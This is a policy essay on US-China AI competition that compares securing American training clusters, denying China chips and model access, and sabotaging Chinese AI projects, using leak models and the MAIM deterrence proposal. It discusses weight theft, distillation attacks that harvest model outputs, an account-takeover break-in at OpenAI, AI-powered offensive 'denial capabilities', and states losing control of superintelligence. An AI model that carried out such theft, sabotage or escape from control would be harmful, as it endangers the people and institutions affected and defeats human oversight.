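# Securing AI training clusters or slowing a rival: fortification, denial and disruption in the US-China AI competition

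## Training clusters, their secrets and the three strategies

The most capable AI models of late 2026 come from a few American companies, and their nearest rivals come from China. Many American officials and researchers believe that the country with the best models will gain a large military and economic advantage. They want the United States to keep its lead but disagree about how. The government could help guard the laboratories and data centers that produce American models, deny Chinese developers the chips and access they need, or damage Chinese projects directly. Which strategy looks sensible depends a good deal on what a training cluster contains and how easily its contents could be stolen or leaked.

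### What a training cluster is

A training cluster is a data center, or several linked ones, whose AI chips work together to train a model. The model starts as a very large file of more or less random numbers. The chips run text and other data through it, measure how far its output is from the right answer and adjust the numbers slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. One chip would need thousands of years, so developers spread the work across many. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips used to train today's frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability so far.

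The chips have to exchange results constantly, so the network that connects them matters almost as much as the chips do. The largest sites draw around a gigawatt of electricity, about what a big nuclear reactor produces, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the cooling system must remove. A failure in any of these systems can halt a training run. Researchers design the run, engineers keep it going, and contractors and technicians look after the building. Many of them have access that a foreign intelligence service would want.

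Clusters also depend on a long supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using machines that only a few firms, chiefly ASML of the Netherlands, can build. This gives the United States and its allies leverage over other countries' compute, the computing power available to train and run models. But they also depend on China. IAPS warns that AI data centers still rely on some components from China, and a hostile supplier could compromise power systems, cooling equipment or cables.

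### What a rival can copy and what it can break

A finished training run produces the model weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without paying for the training, which for a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, data and labor. But the weights fill terabytes, so nobody can memorize them and they are hard to move out unnoticed.

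Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make training work. They are held in code, documents and people's heads, so they can leak in a conversation. In Situational Awareness, an essay series of June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. At that rate, two years of secrets are equivalent to having ten times as many chips, and four years of secrets to having a hundred times as many. He thought stolen weights mattered less in 2024, because a copy of GPT-4 without the methods used to train it would not have helped China much. He expected weights to matter enormously once a model could do AI research by itself, since a thief could then use copies of it to develop the next model.

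The third thing worth having is the model's output. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which copies capability without taking the weights. The original model's owner sells those outputs to customers, so it cannot simply keep them secret. Chinese developers have used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect them in bulk, according to a November 2026 report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The leak share is the fraction of one side's progress that the other obtains through theft, distillation or departing staff.

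All of this is copying, which leaves the owner with everything it had before and may go unnoticed. Sabotage stops or spoils the owner's work, and the attacker gains nothing except a delay to its rival. The two harms call for different defenses. Strict limits on who can read a file, for example, protect the weights but not a substation outside the fence. The harms also affect the victim's lead differently. If one side is six months ahead, sabotage that delays it by two months leaves it four months ahead, while theft of its best weights can leave it with no advantage in capability, at least until it trains something better.

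### Fortification, denial and disruption

Fortification means protecting one's own clusters, weights and insights against theft and sabotage. For example, a company might cut a training cluster off from outside networks and vet everyone who goes in. Denial means withholding inputs from a rival, chiefly chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and model access. American export controls, for example, have kept Nvidia's best chips from Chinese buyers since October 2022. Disruption means actively degrading a rival's AI projects, by anything from a covert cyber operation to a military strike. The precedent usually cited is Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. An AI equivalent would be a covert operation that ruined a Chinese training run.

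Where a measure takes effect usually shows which strategy it belongs to. Fortification changes something on one's own side, denial stops something on its way to the rival, and disruption damages something the rival already has.

When an American company revokes a Chinese firm's access to its model, the firm keeps what it already has but loses an input. This also protects the American company by making its model harder for the firm to distill. Even if that protection is the company's only reason for revoking access, the measure counts as denial because it works by withholding an input.

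Action against smuggled chips can be denial or disruption, depending on when it happens. Customs officers who stop a shipment before it reaches a Chinese buyer are enforcing denial. If an American agency disables chips already running in a Chinese data center, that is disruption, even though the sale broke American law.

Most fortification threatens nobody, but counterintelligence inside a rival's network can look to the rival like the start of an attack. Suppose American agents break into a Chinese intelligence service's computers to learn which American laboratory it has penetrated. This is fortification, because the agents want to protect American secrets and they harm no AI project. If they go on to wipe stolen weights from a Chinese developer's servers, they have moved into disruption. Chinese officials who find the intruders have no reliable way of knowing which of the two they came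 to do.

### Where the competition stands in late 2026

China's best-known developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China, which weakens any plan that depends on slowing one firm. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, so outsiders can test them properly.

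The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the most careful public tests. In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that no outsider had seen in full, such as PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent on PortBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, but the two scored nearly the same on competition mathematics.

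Two months later the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, is similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. That six-month lag is close to the historical norm. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

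Estimates of the gap in hacking ability are slightly shorter. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, scores about the same as closed American models did six to seven months earlier. A fair estimate for late 2026, then, is that the best Chinese models are about half a year behind the best American ones, with a plausible range of four to eight months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on November 27 that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

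These comparisons rest mostly on publicly available models. American companies hold back some of their best work. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users. A spy inside an American laboratory would be after such models, so the lead that security protects is probably somewhat longer than the published figures. It is harder to know how much Chinese companies hold back.

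Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look small. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures don't rule out a lag of half a year. When models can already do nearly everything on a test, their scores bunch together at the top, as they did on CAISI's mathematics problems, and an average over many such tests will make almost any two good models look alike.

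### A lead in months and a lead in capability

The gap between leader and follower can be measured in months, as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, or in capability, as how much more the leader's model can do today. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 does both. It puts the gap at eight months, and it scores DeepSeek V4 at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1260 on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about twelve and a half, so if DeepSeek V4 solves a certain kind of task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 times in 100.

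A short lag between models can come with a very large difference in what they can do. In July, American and British government testers scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32.2 percent on a set of cyber tests on which the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

A lag in months also doesn't convert to a fixed gap in capability. Epoch AI found that open-weight models in 2026 were four months behind on average, or eight points on its capability index. Eight points is also roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months becomes a wider gap in capability.

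A single release can also change the capability figure. On October 26, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro three points behind the best American model on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By December 4 it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). The gap probably widened because new American models were released.

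Measuring the lag in months is also imprecise, as the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Scores rise in jumps as new models are released, so a new Chinese model almost never exactly matches an older American model's score. Dating it by the American model that scored just above it understates the lag, while using the one just below overstates it. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and measure the lag between the lines. A difference of a month or two between estimates therefore deserves little weight.

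The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee concluded in November that the assumption of a safe six-month margin "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity, and cited GLM-5.3 as evidence. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build working cyber exploits from start to finish, much like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The lag has barely changed, whether it is five months or Barry's six to seven, but models have become more capable, so one that is half a year behind the frontier can now do far more damage than such a model could in 2024.

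### How the debate began

The debate over what to do took roughly its present form with Aschenbrenner's essays. He thought that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the intellectual work of a human expert, could plausibly arrive by 2027, and that the companies building it protected it about as well as an ordinary start-up protects its software. He wrote that unless they locked down, they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He contrasted this with the chip controls, under which Washington was accepting large losses for American investors to raise Chinese computing costs perhaps threefold, while the laboratories were letting threefold gains in method leak out.

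Some people objected that tight security would slow American research. Aschenbrenner answered that a country is better off keeping 90 percent of its speed and all of its secrets than keeping its full speed and sharing everything. He also thought the length of the lead mattered for safety as well as for winning, because one or two years would leave time to make very powerful systems safe and one or two months would leave none.

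His 24-month period ended in June 2026. He had expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they could protect their secrets, and they are about half a year ahead. That lead is consistent with his warning, but it is equally consistent with Chinese researchers having worked out most of the secrets themselves, or with his having overestimated the secrets' value.

Aschenbrenner pointed to RAND, the policy research institute, for the details of protection. RAND had just published a scale of five Security Levels for model weights, from SL1, which protects against amateurs, to SL5, which protects against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first.

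Two reports published in spring 2025 argued against simply racing China. In March, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warned that a national project to win the race would invite attack. It described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. In April, *America's Superintelligence Project*, by the consultancy Gladstone AI, argued that a national effort would end up benefiting China unless the government first secured its clusters.

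## The case for securing the clusters first

Gladstone AI's warning rests on an argument that several other writers share. In outline it goes:

1. China can steal from the leading American laboratories.
2. A thief gains much of the value of what a laboratory has built.
3. Faster research at an insecure laboratory therefore speeds up China as well.
4. So the United States should secure its laboratories and clusters before it tries to go faster.

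*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the fullest case for securing the clusters first. It concludes that "until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose." Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded Gladstone AI, spent a year working out how the US government could protect a project to build superintelligence, which they define as AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. They interviewed over 100 people, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and data center executives.

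Taken literally, that claim is wrong. The best American models are about half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones, and they were some months ahead when the brothers were writing. The brothers mean that the United States can't rely on its lead if Chinese spies can steal a laboratory's best work whenever they like.

### How open the laboratories are

Harris and Harris think that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Much of their evidence comes from insiders. During an earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, laboratory employees said that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher said colleagues joked that theirs was the leading Chinese AI lab, since China was probably spying on all of it. This evidence is hard to assess because the sources are anonymous, and a worried employee may know a lot about slack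 security without knowing whether anyone has exploited it.

Later evidence suggests that security is indeed lax. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that assessors put both companies at or below SL3, the middle of RAND's scale. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the two companies, said this was well below what they would need against China. Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and the more advanced state hackers. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so that admission probably deserves more weight than the anonymous interviews.

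Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes how Hacktron, a cybersecurity startup, broke into OpenAI in July and took control of two employees' accounts. Harjas reasons that if startups can get into a laboratory within hours, a state could easily steal its secrets. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, describes what appears to be the same break-in as part of a bug-hunting program, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws. That makes the episode a little less alarming. Getting into an employee's account also falls far short of copying terabytes of weights unnoticed, though it threatens algorithmic insights more directly.

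The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold reaches the same conclusion about the laboratories in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). But he takes most of his account of their weaknesses from Harris and Harris, so he adds little independent evidence.

Harris and Harris think Chinese officials may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than American officials do, because American intelligence agencies are barred from spying on American companies and Chinese agencies are not. If so, an advance made in San Francisco could strengthen China's armed forces before it strengthens America's.

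### What a thief gains

A stolen method stays valuable because the thief can use it in every later training run. Aschenbrenner illustrates this in Situational Awareness with a story from the Second World War. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi, working in the United States, found that graphite might work for slowing neutrons in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him to keep the result secret, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured the same property incorrectly and concluded that graphite would not work. With no American figures to check against, the German project turned to heavy water, a choice Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it.

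The story is unusually favorable to his case. Fermi's secret mattered so much because the Germans had made a mistake that his figures would have exposed. If a rival would have found the right answer within six months anyway, keeping it secret delays them by six months at most.

Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of weights at the moment when a laboratory has a model that can do AI research by itself. A country that was far behind the day before could then race the United States toward superintelligence. He thinks that even if the United States narrowly won, it would have run enormous risks on the way.

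Harjas presses the same point against a plan that some people in AI safety hold in reserve. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) calls this plan burning the lead. If nobody can arrange a global pause, the most safety-minded companies stop just short of superintelligence and spend whatever lead they have on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A company six months ahead would have six months for this work, but if a thief has already taken its automated researcher, it has no lead to spend. So the case for security should also appeal to people who care little about beating China but a great deal about keeping control of AI. One of them is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects very rapid progress soon. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano wants a pause until both alignment and security are much better.

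Harris and Harris describe a still worse sequence that combines theft with sabotage. An American laboratory gets noticeably close to superintelligence. Chinese spies see this and steal what they need to reproduce the work. Chinese agents then begin to sabotage the laboratory in ways that look like accidents or Beijing can deny, while Chinese companies finish the work. The laboratory, which had hoped to win by speed, loses at the last minute. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former officers of the National Security Agency (NSA), consider this the most likely outcome if nothing changes. This is a forecast by people whose profession disposes them to expect the worst, but none of the steps seems far-fetched for a state that believed the stakes were that high.

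The threat of sabotage also makes the weights harder to protect. Suppose a company builds one highly secure data center and an attacker wrecks its power supply. The company must then either stop work while its rival catches up or move the work, including the weights, to a less secure site. Harris and Harris conclude that a country in a race cannot protect its weights from theft without also protecting its data centers from destruction. They credit Dan Hendrycks with noticing an exception. If each country only wants to stop the other from building superintelligence, the owner of a wrecked data center loses time but keeps the model, because it is fairly easy to keep a copy of the weights safe.

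### What security should come before

There is some disagreement among supporters of "security first" about what should come second. Harris and Harris propose three lines of effort. The first is to actively delay China's progress, using some of the most powerful capabilities of American national security agencies. The second is to secure existing frontier research against theft. The third is research toward a superintelligence that people can control, "but only after we have secured it". They put delay first because nobody knows how hard such a system will be to control, and they doubt that faster American research alone would provide enough time.

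So their report supports putting security before speed, but not before sabotage. They expect the three efforts to reinforce one another, and they want offensive operations against Chinese projects from the start. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, puts plugging leaks ahead of chip controls. Harjas goes furthest in putting security before speed. He thinks it makes no sense for America to let its laboratories push the frontier at all until they can withstand attack by a state.

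They all agree that the work cannot wait until the danger is obvious. Arnold notes that secure data centers and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. Aschenbrenner writes that a government that started late would have to either press ahead and hand superintelligence to China, or wait for a crash security program to finish and perhaps lose its lead. He also thinks starting early would take less time away from research overall, because laboratories could tighten their rules step by step. He expects Washington to demand a crackdown eventually, and a laboratory that had done nothing by then would have to change everything at once.

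If theft means that speed mainly helps the rival, the United States has reason to value speed less, but it doesn't follow that it should fortify its clusters and keep racing. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, a podcast interview with the brothers, Jeremie Harris calls the problem overconstrained because the United States may be unable to control a superintelligence and currently has no way to verify a deal with China. The host, Nathan Labenz, saw the same weaknesses as a warning against a national project and would rather try to rebuild trust with China, however slim the chances.

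### A simple model of a leaking lead

None of these writers states the argument mathematically, but a toy model helps show how much depends on the size of the leaks. Its numbers are chosen for illustration and are not estimates.

Let g be the progress that American laboratories make in a year, in some fixed unit of capability. Let s be the leak share, and r the progress that China makes by its own efforts. The United States advances by g. China advances by r plus whatever leaks, which is g times s. The American lead in capability therefore grows each year by

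g(1 − s) − r

Take g = 2, s = 0.5 and r = 1. American researchers achieve twice as much as Chinese ones, but half of it leaks, so both countries advance by two units and the lead stands still. Here is what happens when one of the numbers changes:

| Case | g | s | r | Yearly growth of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Fortification halves the leak share | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
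| Denial or disruption halves China's own progress | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| American research speeds up by half | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Everything leaks | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Everything leaks and American research speeds up by half | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The three improvements have equal effects only because of the starting numbers. In general, an extra unit of American speed adds 1 − s to the growth of the lead, where s is the share that leaks. That is half a unit when half of everything leaks and nothing when everything does. Harris and Harris have the last case in mind when they deny that there is a lead to lose.

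By contrast, sealing leaks is worth more the faster American research goes. Cutting the leak share from 0.5 to 0.25 adds half a unit a year when g is 2, and a whole unit when g is 4. Anyone who expects AI to speed up AI research, as Christiano does, therefore has more reason than most to care about leaks.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how much delay good security can justify. If security halves the leak share from 0.5 to 0.25, American laboratories could work a third more slowly without worsening the growth of their lead. If it halves the share from 0.1 to 0.05, they could slow down by only about 5 percent. Aschenbrenner compares keeping 90 percent of America's speed and all its secrets with keeping full speed and no secrets. The model strongly supports the first option, which yields a gain of 0.8 a year, while the second yields a loss of 1. But no government is choosing between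 losing no secrets and losing all of them, and in intermediate cases, whether security justifies the delay depends on how much is leaking now.

### What the model leaves out

The formula adds leaked progress to China's own without accounting for overlap. Chinese researchers may steal a method they were about to discover, and preventing that theft gains the United States very little. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives some reason to expect a good deal of overlap. Researchers in China now publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. Given those figures, the Asia Society finds it hard to believe that most Chinese advances come from theft or distillation.

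Counting papers is a crude way to judge frontier work, because the leading American companies had largely stopped publishing their methods by 2024. Still, Harris and Harris call Chinese laboratories genuine contenders even without espionage, and cite DeepSeek's models as proof of independent progress. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that America has no lead to lose. If China can make strong progress without espionage, securing American laboratories will slow it less than they suggest.

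Stolen work is also useless without compute. If Chinese developers learn of 80 percent of American advances but have the chips to exploit only half of those, the effective leak share is 40 percent. Chip controls can therefore lower s as well as r. Theft can in turn weaken chip controls, because a stolen method that cuts the compute needed for a result lets China do more with its limited supply of chips. Fortifying clusters cannot stop every kind of leak. Customers can still distill the model that a company sells, and engineers can still take jobs in Beijing.

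The model's most serious gap is that it treats leaks as a steady flow, whereas a theft of weights happens all at once. Suppose the United States starts level with China and, with a leak share of 0.25, pulls ahead by half a unit a year. After four years it leads by two units, and one successful theft of its best weights cuts that lead to about zero. If the chance of such a theft is one in five each year, the chance of avoiding one for five years is only about one in three. A stolen model that can do AI research would also raise r afterwards, and the thief might pull ahead.

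Under Harjas's proposal to stop pushing the frontier, g falls to zero and the lead shrinks by r, or one unit a year. If everything leaks, a halt makes no difference to the lead, which was already shrinking at that rate. If half leaks, the lead would otherwise have held steady, so a year's halt loses one unit, and the United States would need two years to regain it even with the leak share down to 0.25. Steady leaks would therefore justify a halt only if they were nearly total. The risk of a jump is a much stronger reason to halt, but it applies mainly to the period just before a laboratory builds an automated researcher. It gives laboratories little reason to stop years earlier, provided they use the time to improve their security.

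### Why companies might not protect themselves

Companies have commercial reasons to guard models that cost so much to train. Arnold reports that supporters of light regulation rely on this. They argue that firms already want to avoid Chinese domination and technical disasters, so Washington can let them innovate while it uses export controls to slow China. Some industries keep secrets well without being told to. People at quantitative trading firms have told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out a firm's whole advantage, yet these firms manage to keep theirs.

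But a trading firm that leaks a strategy quickly loses money to whoever copies it. When an AI laboratory's methods reach a Chinese developer, much of the harm falls on the country, while the laboratory bears the whole burden of preventing it. That burden may be considerable, because the measures Rosen says the companies need include isolating their systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can see, and both could slow research. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. A laboratory that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for security falls behind American competitors that don't, even though the country would be better off if they all accepted it.

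Harris and Harris mostly blame ignorance, and say that laboratory executives underestimate what foreign spies can do. A former OpenAI researcher they interviewed disagreed, and guessed that the company's leaders fully understand the risk but expect only a light penalty for poor security and fear that tightening it would make them lose the race. The researcher had no direct knowledge of the leaders' thinking. The cause matters because a classified briefing might correct ignorance but would not reduce the fear of falling behind. Harris and Harris say that most frontier laboratories improved their security somewhat after early 2024, so commercial motives, public criticism or both have had some effect.

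Even a company that did everything it could might not be able to protect its model weights alone. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort if that were its top priority, and that reducing the odds to single digits would more or less require a government project. Rosen also thinks the companies need classified threat assessments and specialized expertise from the government. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

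In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a milder rule that would require laboratories to disclose their safety tests and their plans for reducing risks. Arnold values transparency and has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, but he thinks disclosure does little to stop a spy. He would sort models by risk instead. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, and intermediate ones would face mandatory safety evaluations and some state-enforced secrecy. For high-risk models he wants government-audited data centers, federal vetting of staff and a classification system that treats the models and the methods behind them as state secrets.

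A rule that binds every American laboratory means that none falls behind its American competitors by being the first to slow down. They could all still lose ground to China, which no American rule binds. Arnold's tiers would limit that loss by applying the most demanding measures only to the few models most worth stealing, and he wants the government to pay part of the cost.

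## The case for slowing the rival first

Even a perfectly guarded American laboratory can lose its lead to a rival that makes its own discoveries. Some strategists would therefore slow China first, but they disagree about how. Supporters of denial rely mainly on tighter chip controls. Supporters of disruption want the United States to be ready to sabotage Chinese projects, and some want it to start early.

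### Why chips are easier to withhold than secrets

Chips are easier to track than training methods or model weights because customs officers can count them and each one can work in only one data center at a time. Methods and weights can be copied to any number of places, and there is no reliable way to count how many people know a secret method.

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, points to two bottlenecks for Chinese chipmakers. They have no access to extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits and which only ASML builds. They also cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. A government that wants to restrict the supply of chips has only a handful of firms to regulate, most of them in the United States or friendly countries.

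When chip controls fail, the loss is also partial. A smuggled shipment gives China only the chips in it, whereas an engineer who takes a training method to Beijing gives China the whole method for good. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At a few hundred thousand dollars for a server with eight chips, that is perhaps 40,000 to 70,000 chips. A Chinese developer could do a lot with those, but the largest American clusters have hundreds of thousands. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a government that tightened lax controls would recover much of what it had lost.

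Denial also makes theft less valuable by limiting how many copies of a stolen model China can run. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington strengthened its restrictions. If American laboratories could then run a million copies of an automated AI researcher, a Chinese developer that stole the weights could run about 90,000. That is still far more researchers than any laboratory employs, so chip controls would reduce the harm from such a theft but not eliminate it.

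In the toy model of a leaking lead, suppose that a shortage of chips halves both China's own progress and its use of what leaks. The lead, which stood still at the starting point, would then grow each year by

2 × (1 − 0.25) − 0.5 = 1

Either effect alone would add only half a unit. A real shortage might not halve both, but someone who expects a lot of theft still has good reason to care about chips.

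The physical argument has a gap, because a developer can use a chip without possessing it. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The controls do not stop them, because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper in May. A data center's owner can usually find out who is renting its machines, so it seems a better law could narrow the gap.

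### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic thinks that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers but too little compute, and that they stay close to the frontier by getting around the chip controls and distilling American models. It writes that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act against both practices. The current lead is about half a year.

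The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes, and China won't match the models American companies are releasing until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up for the gap by putting AI to use faster at home and selling cheap models and data centers abroad.

Anthropic gives no calculation for its figure of a 12 to 24 month lead, but Situational Awareness has figures that allow a rough one. In it, Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute was growing about threefold a year and that methods were improving as fast. Together, these multiply effective compute by about ten each year. At that rate, having 11 times as many chips is worth slightly more than a year, the bottom of Anthropic's range. For the lead to reach two years, China would also have to fall behind in methods. The lead could be shorter than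 a year if Chinese developers pooled their chips for one big training run while American companies spread theirs over many products.

Some critics of the controls expect scarcity to make Chinese researchers more inventive. Anthropic replies that finding better methods takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments, and that a better method is worth more to whoever has more chips. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound as models do more of the research. The argument is fairly strong for methods that researchers can only test at large scale, and weaker for ideas that work on a small model.

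Critics also warn that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic notes that Beijing was already spending heavily on that industry years before the controls began. It also cites projections, based on Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. How much time the controls have bought is disputed.

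Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks, which harvest a model's outputs to train another model, are illegal. It also wants American laboratories to share information about the attacks with one another and with the government. It expects chip controls to help limit them, since a developer needs a certain amount of compute to distill a model effectively.

The effect of closing these two channels depends on how much of China's progress comes through them. The paper gives striking examples of both but does not estimate their combined share. Closing them would slow China greatly if smuggled chips, rented chips and distilled outputs account for most of its progress, but much less if Chinese developers could do nearly as well with their own methods and the chips they can get legally.

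Anthropic also presents a longer lead as good for safety. It worries that in a close race companies would rush models out and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and it thinks Beijing would be more willing to discuss safety if the United States were far ahead. As in Aschenbrenner's version of this argument, the benefit depends on the leader using the extra time for safety, and the paper does not commit Anthropic to slowing down if the lead grows.

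Anthropic has a commercial interest in what it proposes, which it does not mention. Chinese developers compete with it, often at much lower prices, and distillation lets them copy a product it sells. It asks the government for tighter chip controls, action on distillation and promotion of American AI abroad, the last of which would bring it customers. Nvidia is not neutral either, since it loses sales to China because of the controls and has lobbied against them. Some of Anthropic's evidence, such as the criminal charges and the gaps in the law, is easy to check. The size of the lead it promises is a judgment, and it deserves more caution because the company would profit if Washington believed it.

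None of Anthropic's requests concerns security at American laboratories. This omission is surprising because the company admitted weaknesses in its own protections three months later. A 24-month lead would be worth much less if a spy could steal the leading model.

### Why Gladstone AI wants to go on the offensive

Harris and Harris think that security measures alone will not protect an American superintelligence project, largely because secure sites and supply chains take years to build. In early 2025, many people in Silicon Valley told them that AI able to automate most software engineering was less than a year away. If the danger arrives before the defenses are finished, the project will need some way to hold the attacker back in the meantime.

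They therefore want to pair the project from the start with "an offensive counterintelligence motion that disrupts similar projects by adversaries". Counterintelligence ordinarily means catching spies, but the brothers use the word to include attacks on the rival's own AI work, so their proposal counts as disruption. They think no defenses will hold without it, which makes sense because a rival whose own projects are running smoothly can keep probing American defenses for as long as it likes and needs to succeed only once.

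Whenever the American project's researchers developed an AI capability that could delay rival projects, the intelligence agencies would quickly use it against them. What the agencies learned would then guide the researchers' next work. Harris and Harris call the main products of this effort "AI-powered denial capabilities", using denial in the military sense of stopping an enemy from acting. They redacted most of their description of what these capabilities would do.

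The brothers acknowledge that such a system would be useless if it behaved unpredictably or carried out its orders with disastrous side effects. But doubts about control are one of their reasons for wanting delay. If the best tools for gaining time are themselves powerful AI systems, the United States would have to solve part of the control problem before it could gain the time to solve the rest. Human-run cyber operations avoid that difficulty, at least in the early stages.

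### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage for a very different purpose, deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They think the leading AI powers are already in a similar standoff, whether or not they recognize it.

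A state that has fallen behind in AI may learn from its intelligence service that a rival is close to artificial superintelligence (ASI). If the rival keeps control of the system, it may gain a military advantage that nobody can counter. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, including the state that stayed out of the race. Both outcomes threaten the lagging state's survival, so it has a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* begins a summary of the argument with this fear for survival.

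A state that wants to slow a rival's AI project probably has the means to do it. A frontier cluster is hard to hide and needs enormous amounts of electricity, and thousands of people work on the models and the buildings. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotaging such a project is much easier than defending it. The rival can follow the same reasoning, and if it expects an attack before its bid for dominance can succeed, it has little to gain by making the bid.

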